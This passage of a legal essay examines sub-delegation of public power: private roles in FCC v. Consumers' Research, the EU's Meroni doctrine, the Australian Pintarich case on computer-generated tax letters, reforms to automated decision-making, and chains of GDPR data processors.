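Still, they suggest that Williams drew the line between subordinates and outsiders too sharply. An agency head can dismiss a political appointee more easily than a tenured official, and can take back a delegated power only if she knows it exists. Feinstein and Nou suggest that agencies review decisions made under delegated powers, let delegations expire after a fixed period, and reconsider them when a new president takes office. Expiry would help because appointees would have to decide whether to renew even delegations they had never heard of.

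## Public power in private hands: FCC v. Consumers' Research and Meroni

When an agency relies on a private company instead of its own civil servants, American courts also apply a constitutional limit. The Supreme Court considered that limit in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a dispute about a charge on telephone carriers.

### From Congress to the phone bill

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the statute in *U.S. Telecom*, also required the FCC to collect money from carriers to help customers they might otherwise neglect, an aim officially called universal service. The money pays for a discount on poor households' phone bills, usually $9.25 a month, and for service in rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals.

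The FCC, rather than Congress, sets the charge. Each quarter it divides the expected cost of its programmes by the carriers' total expected revenue, and every carrier pays the resulting percentage of its own expected revenue. If the programmes are expected to cost 25% of total revenue, a carrier that expects to earn $100 million pays $25 million, which it may recover from its customers.

The figures come from the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit owned by an association of carriers. It estimates the cost of the programmes and adds up the revenue forecasts carriers submit. The FCC reviews the figures and publishes the percentage, which counts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. Under FCC rules, nine of the company's 19 directors represent the telecommunications industry, and seven represent groups that benefit from the money, such as schools and libraries.

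The percentage for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2. The non-profit Consumers' Research, along with a carrier and several consumers, asked the FCC to set it at zero. The FCC took no action, so the charge took effect and the challengers went to court. They argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, and that the FCC had then given it to a private company.

### How much Congress must decide

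The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Courts have long held that Congress may not delegate that power but may leave agencies some discretion in carrying out a law. Since *J.W. Hampton* (1928), the Supreme Court has asked whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The statute must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, and broader powers require more guidance.

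The test is lenient. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (Whittingham, 2025) counts only two times the Court has struck down federal statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One of those statutes let the President approve codes of fair competition for whole industries, with almost no standards to follow. The Court has since upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

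The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the telephone charge also passed. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, relied on the requirement that contributions be "sufficient" to support universal service. She read this as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may not collect more than its programmes need. The maximum is a meaningful limit because the FCC cannot design the programmes as it likes. The Act names the people they are for, and Kagan held that a subsidised service must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by most residential customers.

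Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He pointed out that the Act tells the FCC only to "consider" several of these criteria, and that the FCC itself had said since 1997 that a service need not meet them all. He argued that the majority had rewritten the statute to save it.

Gorsuch's best argument was about tax. As far as he could find, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had fixed the rate. The only exceptions anyone had found were old property taxes for which Congress had fixed the total instead. Here Congress had fixed neither. The percentage carriers paid rose from under 4 in 1998 to nearly 37 in 2025 without any change to the statute. Part of the rise came from carriers earning less from long-distance calls, but Gorsuch calculated that total spending had also nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan started her comparison in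 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found a much smaller increase, from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

Kagan replied that Congress could satisfy the challengers by capping the charge at $5 trillion, which would restrain no one. Gorsuch answered, persuasively, that members of Congress would never pass a $5 trillion tax because they would have to defend it to their voters. If they did pass one, voters would know whom to blame, which they cannot tell from the word "sufficient."

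Precedent was a bigger problem for Gorsuch. Congress has often let agencies raise money without a cap, for instance from banks for deposit insurance. He called those payments fees, because they cover a cost the payer creates or a benefit it receives. But the Court had held in 1989 that the difference between a tax and a fee does not matter to the nondelegation doctrine.

Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but added that he was more concerned about delegation to an agency whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss, since no elected official answers for what it does. He did not think the FCC was such an agency, because no statute protects its commissioners from dismissal.

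### Advice that the agency rarely changes

A different test applies when the power goes to a private party. The private party must work under a government agency's authority, and the agency must keep the decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), a statute let large coal producers and a majority of miners agree on wages and hours that would bind the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some businesses power over their competitors. Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940).

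Judge Oldham (2024), writing for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that heard the telephone case, held in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* that an agency must have the final say, must actually use it, and must supervise the private party closely. He thought the FCC failed the first requirement because the company's figures could take effect without formal approval. He wrote that Congress could not let the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin set the defence budget "unless Congress intervenes to revise it".

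The FCC also failed the second requirement, because it seemed to accept whatever the company proposed. It claimed to have changed the figures three times, but one change rounded .09044 to .091 because some carriers' computers could not handle five decimal places, and the FCC had not initiated the other two.

Kagan disagreed on both points. The FCC reviews the company's figures before it publishes the percentage, so the 14-day rule only ends a further period in which the FCC can reconsider. She also held that it does not matter how often the FCC changes the figures, because the company's advice cannot take effect without the FCC's agreement, and that is enough "regardless of how freely given" the agreement is.

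She gave two possible innocent explanations for the lack of changes. The company shows the FCC its projections informally before submitting them, so the two may settle disagreements in private. The FCC's rules also set who is eligible and how to calculate most subsidies, which may leave little to disagree about.

Both explanations are plausible, but an agency that checked nothing could offer them too. Oldham had evidence against the second. According to an official report from 2008, the rural programme made nearly a billion dollars of payments wrongly or in the wrong amount in a single year. If spending departs that far from the rules, the rules do not determine the charge as tightly as Kagan assumed.

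Her test is easier to meet than Judge Williams's ban on rubber-stamping in *U.S. Telecom*, or the test that the trustees failed in *Learoyd*. This may be partly because the private party adds up forecasts, which takes much less judgment than deciding whether a telephone market can support competition.

Justice Jackson agreed with the result but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation. Gorsuch thought the delegation to the FCC was enough to decide the case and did not rule on the company's role, so no justice voted to hold that role unlawful.

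The decision soon affected the regulation of horse racing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, writes safety and anti-doping rules for racetracks under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down the original arrangement because the commission had only limited power to review the rules. Congress then gave the commission the power to change them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the revised rule-making arrangement but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, while another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld both. On 30 June 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the two courts to reconsider.

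The rule-making fits Kagan's test well, since the commission makes the final decision on every rule. Enforcement fits less easily, because the authority investigates and penalises people, and the commission reviews the penalty only afterwards.

### Can two lawful steps be unlawful together?

Oldham had strong doubts about both delegations but held only that their combination was unlawful. The court split 9–7, according to Bloomberg Government's *Telecom Subsidy Case Is Part of Bigger Push to Curb Agency Power* (2024).

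Oldham's main precedent was *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), which concerned a board that oversees accountants. The President could not freely dismiss the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they could not freely dismiss the members of the board. The Supreme Court had earlier accepted each kind of protection separately, but it held that the two together left the President with too little control. Oldham inferred that arrangements that are lawful separately can be unlawful in combination. He added that no earlier government programme had combined such a broad delegation with such a large private role. He also thought citizens could not tell whether to blame Congress, the FCC or the company for the size of the charge.

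Kagan replied that the two protections in *Free Enterprise Fund* both limited the President's power to dismiss, so each made the other worse. The two delegation rules differ because one prevents an agency from legislating and the other prevents private parties from governing. If the FCC does not legislate and the company does not govern, there is nothing to combine. The Court had also rejected both objections in *Sunshine Anthracite*, one after the other, without going on to consider them in combination.

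This is convincing as long as the company decides nothing. But a vague first step makes the second harder to supervise. Oldham noted that the coal statute listed the costs that minimum prices had to reflect, such as labour, supplies and insurance. The commission could check a proposed price against that list. When the instruction is looser, the agency and the courts have less to check the adviser's figures against. Judges could deal with this by examining the second step more closely when the first is vague, without a separate rule about combinations.

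### Is this the rule from agency law?

The constitutional doctrine looks like a larger-scale version of the maxim about agents. The people gave legislative power to Congress, so Congress holds a delegated power and cannot delegate it further. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the legislature cannot transfer its power because it is "but a delegated power from the people". In *J.W. Hampton*, which also introduced the intelligible principle, the Supreme Court said that the maxim had been applied more widely to American constitutions than in private law.

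Gary Lawson, a law professor, has developed the comparison furthest. In *A Great Power of Attorney* (2017), he and Guy Seidman read the Constitution as a document by which the people appoint agents to manage their affairs. The Constitution's first readers would have known the ordinary rules for such documents, including the rule against sub-delegation. Lawson therefore thinks "non-subdelegation" would be a better name for the nondelegation doctrine.

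Oldham used this argument against the FCC, quoting Kent, Story and an earlier writer on agency, Samuel Livermore. If agencies are agents of the people's representatives, he reasoned, they must use their powers themselves unless Congress permits otherwise or the task is ministerial. The Act never mentions the company. Congress itself had created the private role in the two cases where the Supreme Court had accepted one, which concerned coal boards and a vote of tobacco growers.

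The Supreme Court did not resolve this point, because the challengers had dropped their argument that the Act did not authorize the FCC to use the company. The question is close to the one in *U.S. Telecom*, and the FCC might have won on it too, since Williams let agencies take advice and facts from outsiders.

In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley reject the historical claim behind the nondelegation doctrine. They argue that the founders saw no constitutional objection to a legislature letting others make rules under a statute, as long as it could take the power back. They read Locke's ban on "transferring" legislative power as a ban on giving it away permanently. They also cite laws passed by early Congresses, such as a 1790 act that let three officials grant patents for any invention they thought "sufficiently useful and important".

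Gorsuch accepts that early Congresses gave the President wide discretion over patents, military pensions and post roads, but replies that these were not traditionally matters for legislation. A federal property tax of 1798 is harder to explain that way, because it left officials to value every taxpayer's land without detailed instructions. Oldham replied that Congress had itself fixed the total at $2 million, and that valuing land means finding a fact. The valuers' evidence in *Learoyd* suggests that valuation may not be so simple.

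Another objection accepts the comparison with agency law but describes the parties differently. Justice Scalia wrote that officials who carry out a statute act "not as the 'delegate' of Congress, but as the agent of the People". On this view, the officials are like the auctioneer in the Indian Contract Act's example, and Congress is like the solicitor who found him. But Congress also decides how much the officials may do, and if it decides almost nothing, it has handed them its own job.

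Lawson's comparison also brings in Story's exceptions. The Supreme Court has said that Congress "simply cannot do its job" without delegating under broad instructions, which is much the same allowance Story made for indispensable sub-delegation. Oldham called the founding-era rule as well established as any proposition of law, but for Coke's part in its history he cited Duff and Whiteside, who blamed the misprint.

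### Meroni and the scrap metal levy

The European Court of Justice had considered a similar chain in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority ran the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. To keep imported scrap metal affordable, it made steelmakers pay into a fund that subsidised the imports. It let two Brussels bodies set up under private law run the fund. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, did not report how much scrap it had bought, so the Brussels bodies estimated the amount and the High Authority ordered Meroni to pay. Meroni challenged the order and won.

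The court gave two main reasons. The first was that nobody can pass on more power than they hold. When this rule applies to each step in a delegation chain, it is called attenuation. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and publish certain information, and companies could challenge it in court. It had not placed the Brussels bodies under the same restrictions, so it had given them more power than it had itself.

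The court's second reason was that the Brussels bodies had too much freedom in deciding how to calculate the levy. The High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it could review strictly against objective criteria. Wide discretion would let the delegate make its own choices, and responsibility for them would move to the delegate. The treaty had divided power among several institutions, and the court regarded that balance as a protection for the companies subject to the treaty.

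The High Authority had kept the right to refuse to approve the bodies' decisions, but the court held that this was not enough. The court also relied on the High Authority's own statement that it adopted their figures without adding anything. *Meroni* is therefore stricter than *Consumers' Research*, where the power to refuse was enough even if the FCC almost never used it.

The American company might still pass the European test. Anyone who objects to its actions can ask the FCC for a fresh review, and the company must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear. Those duties answer much of the first objection in *Meroni*. The second would depend on whether estimating the cost of a programme is a defined task, as Kagan thought, or a choice about how much to spend, as Oldham thought.

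### The short-selling case

The EU now has dozens of specialised agencies, and a strict reading of *Meroni* would leave them little to decide. The question reached the court when the United Kingdom challenged part of a 2012 regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban short selling throughout the EU in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The British government argued that ESMA would have to make difficult judgments about markets and economic policy, which *Meroni* did not allow.

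In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014), the court rejected the challenge. It noted that the bodies in *Meroni* were private, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA. It also noted that ESMA could act only against a threat to the markets or financial stability that had cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA had to consult other bodies and consider whether a ban would do disproportionate harm to the market. Any measure was temporary, and ESMA had to review it at least every three months. The court concluded that the power was precisely defined and that judges could review how ESMA used it.

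The court said it was applying *Meroni*, but it relaxed the rule for public agencies. Whether short selling threatens financial stability is a matter of judgment on which experts may well disagree during a crisis. *Meroni* had also required the delegating authority to supervise how the power was used, while the 2014 judgment put more weight on conditions written in advance and on later review by a court. Those conditions resemble the ones Kagan found in the Telecommunications Act, though the European court examined them more closely than the intelligible principle test usually requires.

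The court distinguished public agencies from the private bodies in *Meroni*, so its judgment gives much less support to an EU institution that delegates a discretionary power to a company.

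## Decisions made by a computer: Pintarich

Public bodies also leave parts of their work to software, and a program may send what looks like an official decision when no person has made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a letter of this kind was a decision.

### A letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich, a businessman, filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The statute gave the power to cancel interest to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to his deputies. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, could use it in a deputy's name.

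Celantano and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December and gave different accounts of the call. According to Celantano's note, he said that Pintarich must pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled being told that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano then keyed some information into a template for bulk letters. The computer system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, and the office sent it on 8 December without Celantano reading it. The letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included an estimate of the interest up to that date. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

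Pintarich's bank lent him money on the strength of the letter, and he paid on time. When his accountant asked about the interest in February, Celantano replied that the office was still considering it. In May 2015 the office demanded another 344,604.90 dollars. It later said it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich asked the court to set aside the May 2016 decision, arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again.

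### What counts as a decision

All three judges read the letter as Pintarich did, as an agreement to settle the whole debt for the lump sum. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody at the office had reached a conclusion about the interest.

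Celantano had not even tried to reach a decision, because he mistakenly believed he could not cancel more than $75,000. That limit came from an internal policy. His legal authority had no limit, so he could have made the decision that the letter announced.

The majority took their test from a 1999 refugee case about a tribunal member who had signed his decision and handed it to staff. The court had to decide whether the decision was already final when more arguments arrived later that day. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, thought the judge in that case had described how decisions usually come about and had not set a minimum that every decision must meet. He pointed to a case in which two organisers each wanted to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one permit, the council also refused the other,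 whether or not anyone had thought about the refusal.

Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. The office had assigned the request to Celantano, who had the authority to grant it, and Pintarich had no warning of a mistake. Kerr compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. He also thought that the usual expectation that a decision involves a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk.

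The majority replied that such a mismatch was unlikely to happen often. Celantano's evidence that the office had hundreds of template letters makes this doubtful.

The tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, since Australian law sometimes allows an agency to disregard its own invalid decision and decide again. It chose not to, so the outcome depended on whether any decision had been made at all.

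### Why the ruling cut against the citizen

The rule that the right person must decide helped the dockers in *Barnard* and the detainee in *Adams*, because the decisions had harmed them. The letter favoured Pintarich, so a similar requirement helped the tax office. An agency can use such a requirement to withdraw a favourable result that a citizen has already relied on.

The agency also holds most of the evidence about what its officers were thinking. Celantano's testimony and notes showed that he had reached no conclusion, but Pintarich had seen neither when he went to the bank. The majority accepted that people might think the result unfair, and said an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter. That protection is limited when the evidence comes from the agency's own staff. Kerr added that the bank might suffer too, since it had lent the money believing the letter stated the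 whole debt.

Private law can treat an outsider better. In *Kelly v Fraser*, an employee could rely on a manager's report of an approval that the pension trustees had never given. Pintarich might have made a comparable argument, because the tax office had made Celantano the person who told him his position. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has acted on. They then refused to let him, because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised these points at the trial. Kerr thought the points had some potential merit. They might still have failed, because only three days after the letter the office sent Pintarich a statement showing that interest was still building up.

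The majority's test could also hurt someone whom a computer refuses, because the agency might say that there is no decision for a court to review if nobody thought about the refusal. But the majority accepted that a mental process may not be necessary for every legal purpose, and they distinguished the polo case partly because it concerned a right to review. A citizen may therefore be able to challenge a computer's refusal as a decision, even though a citizen cannot enforce a computer's favourable letter as one.

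### Tool, delegate or no decision?

The legal effect of an automated result depends on how a court describes the system's role.

On the simplest description, an official made the decision and used the system as a tool, so there is no improper delegation. Sales accepts that a court may see little difficulty where a person actively decides with a system's help, but he suggests that the person must exercise meaningful oversight of the decision, have the authority and competence to change it, and have considered all the relevant data. This is stricter than Justice Kagan's test in *Consumers' Research*, under which it did not matter how rarely the FCC changed the figures it received. An official who approves 200 recommendations a day would find it hard to meet Sales's conditions. Sales also mentions the risk of "judgmental atrophy", in which people stop using their own judgment because the system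 does the work.

A tool can also shape a result before the official sees the case. The Home Office once used a program to give visa applications risk ratings. A person may have made each final decision, but according to Sales, the ratings significantly affected the outcomes.

If the system settles the result and no official considers it, a court may find that the public body has delegated its power. The decision is then invalid, as the dock board's suspensions were, unless the statute allows the delegation. Sales warns that permission to delegate to a human does not necessarily cover an automated system. *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* (Miller, 2023), by the ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales, argues that only a human being or another legal person, such as a statutory corporation, can hold a statutory function. On this view, nobody can delegate such a function to software,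 so a court that calls a system a delegate is in effect holding the decision invalid.

A court could also follow *Pintarich* and find that nobody has made a decision. The court would then have nothing to set aside, and the agency could still use its power in any way the law allows. A person who received a refusal would in principle still be waiting for an answer, and might seek a court order requiring the agency to give one. An agency that has relied on a program for years could face serious trouble, because there might be no decision supporting any of the payments it has made.

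One way to avoid that result is to look for the mental process at an earlier stage. Suppose a statute gives a fixed payment to everyone over 70 with an income below a certain amount. Officials can reach a general conclusion in advance about what the statute requires, then write a program that applies it to each person.

This does not work well for discretionary decisions. Someone who holds a discretion may adopt a policy but must stay willing to depart from it in an unusual case. Refusing to do so "fetters" the discretion, which is unlawful. Sales, citing a 2019 article by the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, says courts may therefore find automated systems unsuitable where a policy needs exceptions. Miller thinks that under current Australian law an agency cannot, in practice, fully automate a discretionary decision.

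The objection about fettering fits simple programs best, because they apply fixed criteria. Sales defines AI as something more flexible, whose answers even its programmers may not foresee. Such a system might respond sensibly to a case nobody had planned for, and so fetter the discretion less. But because its designers have not decided that case in advance, it is harder to say that any official decided it, which strengthens the objection about delegation.

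### Could software act for a minister?

A court could avoid the delegation problem by extending *Carltona* to software, so that a program's output would count as the minister's own decision, just as an official's decision does. Miller thinks the doctrine's reasoning is general enough to cover at least some uses of automated systems. The volume of modern government work supports this view, since a benefits department may have to calculate millions of claims every month. The minister could answer to Parliament for the program as well as for the staff.

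Miller reads *Carltona* as resting on necessity. On his reading, a department cannot rely on it merely because software is faster or cheaper. This limit may be hard to apply over time, because a department that replaces most of its caseworkers with a program will soon be unable to manage without the program. It would be odd if dismissing the staff gave the department a legal power it had lacked before.

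Sales objects that legislators often did not think about automated decisions, even when they passed fairly recent statutes, so a court cannot easily infer that Parliament meant to permit them. In 1943, by contrast, everyone knew that civil servants did most of a minister's work.

Software is also not an official. A minister could accept responsibility for a program, but *Oladehinde* also requires the official to be suitably senior, and seniority has no obvious meaning for software.

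A program cannot be disciplined either. An official who might lose a promotion over a careless decision has a reason to take care, and one who doubts an instruction can ask a superior. Some systems are designed to refer uncertain cases to a person, so Miller goes too far in saying that a machine cannot doubt its own output, but even those systems have no career to protect. The minister could instead discipline the people who bought or tested the program, which might encourage them to test it properly but would not make anyone look carefully at the next applicant's file.

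The absence of human judgment is a harder objection to answer. In *Carltona* an official had at least considered whether to take the factory. If no official has considered a case, there is no judgment for the minister to adopt. Supporters of extending *Carltona* could point to the judgment of the people who designed the system. That answer is reasonable when the system applies fixed rules, but when the decision involves discretion, it raises the problem of fettering again.

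Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, concludes that the existing law on delegation faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms. He traces the modern English doctrine to the 1940s, when courts were responding to what they saw as the needs of modern government. The doctrine was supposed to keep discretion, and the political accountability that goes with it, in the right hands, but in his view it came to permit a great deal of delegation. If he is right, judges have had little practice in deciding when a department has delegated too much, even to people.

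### Statutes that let a computer decide

A legislature can answer the question itself. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions that certain migration laws allow or require the minister to make. The Act treats a program's decision as the minister's own. Kerr mentioned a 2011 statute on business names that also lets computer programs make decisions for a government agency.

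A provision like this settles who made the decision. The applicant has a decision to challenge, the minister must defend it, and the department cannot easily disown it by showing that nobody thought about it. Section 495B of the same Act also lets the minister replace certain computer decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant.

Such a provision might not have helped Pintarich even if tax law had contained one. A court could have held that it covered only programs that the agency intended for making decisions, and Celantano used a program to write a letter, not to decide about the interest.

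Section 495A also leaves much of the ordinary law in place. The minister must still act reasonably and consider the matters the statute requires. Many statutes let a minister act only if "satisfied" of something, and treating a program's decision as the minister's does not obviously mean that the minister was satisfied. The phrase "under the minister's control" could mean that someone checks the results or only that someone could switch the program off.

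German law restricts automated decisions in a way that section 495A does not. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to judge how a vague term applies to the facts. The German rule draws roughly the same distinction as the old maxim, because it lets a computer perform only tasks that need no judgment.

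Someone still has to decide which tasks need judgment. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, lists some clear examples in its guidance to departments, *Automated decision making* (2025). They include deciding whether a person is fit and proper, has made reasonable efforts or has appropriate qualifications. Other tasks look mechanical until an unusual case appears.

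*The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) discusses *Johnson*, a 2020 decision of the English Court of Appeal about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. To make the benefit easy for a computer to calculate, the regulations counted the wages a person received in each monthly period. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two months' wages could fall in one period and sharply reduce the benefit. The government argued that a system with millions of claimants needed simple inputs. The court held that the rule was irrational because it made no allowance for something as ordinary as an early payday, even though the regulations had authorised the calculation.

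In *Bridges*, decided in the same year, South Wales Police used facial recognition software in public places. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty because they had not satisfied themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable racial bias. The court also found that the legal framework left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A public body that calls software its tool must still find out how well the software works.

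### Reform in 2026

*Johnson* and *Bridges* concerned rationality, privacy and equality, so they did not settle whether using an automated system can be an improper delegation. The question was still open in June 2026, when *Decision making machines?*, by the barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026), listed "Unlawful delegation?" among the challenges that automated decisions pose for the courts.

The Law Commission has taken up the question for England and Wales. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) describes a legal framework for automated decisions as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". It lists as an open question whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to perform a particular statutory function. The project starts with a scoping phase to identify important systems across government and the legal barriers they face. The Commission will then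 look at general solutions and work with individual departments. It may recommend a single legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice. A guide could help officials use automated systems carefully, but it could not give them a power Parliament had withheld.

Britain's relaxed data protection rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*. With some exceptions, the old rule prohibited solely automated decisions that significantly affected a person. As Sales explains, the prohibition now covers only especially sensitive data such as medical records. For other personal data, organisations must tell people about the automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards may give a refused applicant a person who has to consider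 the case, which Pintarich lacked. But they regulate the use of personal data and do not change which minister or board a statute empowers to decide.

Australian reform began with the "Robodebt" scandal. This government program calculated welfare debts by assuming that people had earned their income evenly over time, which was often false. The government later refunded 740 million dollars to more than 381,000 people. A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023 and recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation on such a framework, held from November 2024 to January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework in July 2026.

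Until the framework exists, the main control is how the government drafts bills. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself. Senate committees then check whether a bill would let a computer make discretionary decisions or apply fixed criteria too rigidly.

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and would give humans the power to override it. According to an article on her website, *push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards. New Zealand is at an earlier stage, and its justice minister asked the country's law commission in April to review the same subject, according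 to the commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

Another Australian bill would extend automation to discretionary decisions under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. According to Barlow, in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, the bill would allow computers to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments and form a state of mind. The reference to a state of mind would address the majority's objection in *Pintarich*, because the law would treat the program as having supplied the mental process. A disabled person whose application was refused by the program would then have a decision to challenge, even if no official had considered the application.

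## Chains of data processors: Article 28 of the GDPR

Personal data often passes along a longer chain than any in the cases so far. An online shop may keep its customer records with a software company, which rents servers from a cloud company, which uses a support firm in another country. Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, allows such chains but sets conditions for every step. The regulation has applied since May 2018.

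In this example the shop is the controller, because it decides what the personal data is for and how to use it. The software company is a processor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf and normally only on the shop's documented instructions. Lawyers call the cloud company and the support firm sub-processors, although the GDPR's definition of a processor covers them too.

A processor resembles an agent but does not need the power to change the controller's legal position. A company that only stores a list of addresses is a processor, so Article 28 covers mechanical work that the old maxim would have treated as ministerial. This makes sense because a storage company can lose or leak the addresses without making a decision about them.

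### Permission, notice and passed-down duties

A processor may not engage another processor without the controller's "prior specific or general written authorisation". *Controller and processor*, the British version of this GDPR chapter, keeps this wording.

According to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a specific permission names the sub-processor, the work and the period (*Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*, 2024). If the processor asks for a specific permission and the controller does not reply in time, the request counts as refused.

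A controller that gives general permission accepts that the list of sub-processors may change. The processor must tell the controller about each intended addition or replacement early enough for the controller to object. If the controller does nothing, the change can go ahead. The processor has to draw attention to the change, so editing a web page without notifying the controller is probably not enough. *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the usual practice, in which the contract lists the approved sub-processors and the processor also publishes the list online and uses it to notify customers of proposed changes.

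The word "prior" rules out the kind of ratification that agency law allows. If a processor engages a sub-processor without authorisation on Monday and the controller finds out on Tuesday, the controller can permit the sub-processor's work from Wednesday, but the processor has still broken the rule.

The processor must also bind the sub-processor by contract to the same data protection duties that the processor owes the controller. If the shop's contract requires the software company to delete the records when the work ends and to allow inspections, the cloud company must accept those duties too. This requirement is close to the first reason in *Meroni*, which was that the High Authority had failed to place the Brussels bodies under the restrictions that applied to the High Authority itself.

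If the sub-processor fails in these duties, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller, much as an agent answers for a subagent. The shop can therefore claim against the software company for the cloud company's failure, and does not need a direct contract with the cloud company, of the kind the Calico Printers' Association lacked. But the software company may be unable to pay, and its contract may cap its liability. Article 28 does not say whether such a cap is compatible with full liability.

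Under Article 82, anyone harmed by unlawful processing, such as a customer, has their own claim. They can recover the whole loss from any controller or processor that shares responsibility for it, which can then seek a contribution from the others.

Regulators can also impose fines. Under Article 83, the maximum for breaching Article 28 is €10 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4 per cent for breaching the basic principles, such as by having no legal ground for using the data. An unauthorised disclosure may breach both Article 28 and the basic principles.

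Article 28 also treats a processor as a controller if it determines the purposes and means of the processing itself. The EDPB regards the choice of who receives the data as an essential decision about means, which belongs to the controller. A processor that chooses recipients on its own therefore risks being treated as a controller, although choosing one sub-processor may not amount to deciding the purposes as well.

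### How far down the chain a controller must look

In July 2024 the Danish regulator asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every company in the chain or only the first line of sub-processors. The EDPB answered in October that the controller must identify every company. The controller should always have each company's name, address, contact person and a description of its work to hand, however low the risk. The processor should supply these details without being asked and keep them up to date.

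One reason is that customers may ask who has their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller must normally name the actual recipients. It may give only the categories of recipient if it cannot identify them or shows that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The controller also has to react quickly to a data breach several steps down the chain. If a company in the middle becomes insolvent or stops answering, the controller needs to know whom to contact further down.

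The controller must also check that every company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees that it will protect the data. This duty always applies, but how much checking it requires depends on the risk. A questionnaire and a recognised security certificate might be enough for a list of furniture orders, while hospital records would need more checks, perhaps including an inspection. The controller must repeat the check at suitable intervals, just as trustees must keep an agent's work under review.

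The controller does not have to do all the checking of sub-processors itself. The first processor should propose only suitable sub-processors, and the controller may rely on the information that processor provides. The controller should look further if the information seems incomplete or inaccurate or raises questions, and it should check more thoroughly when the risk is high. It does not have to collect every contract in the chain, and can decide case by case whether it needs to see one to show that it has complied.

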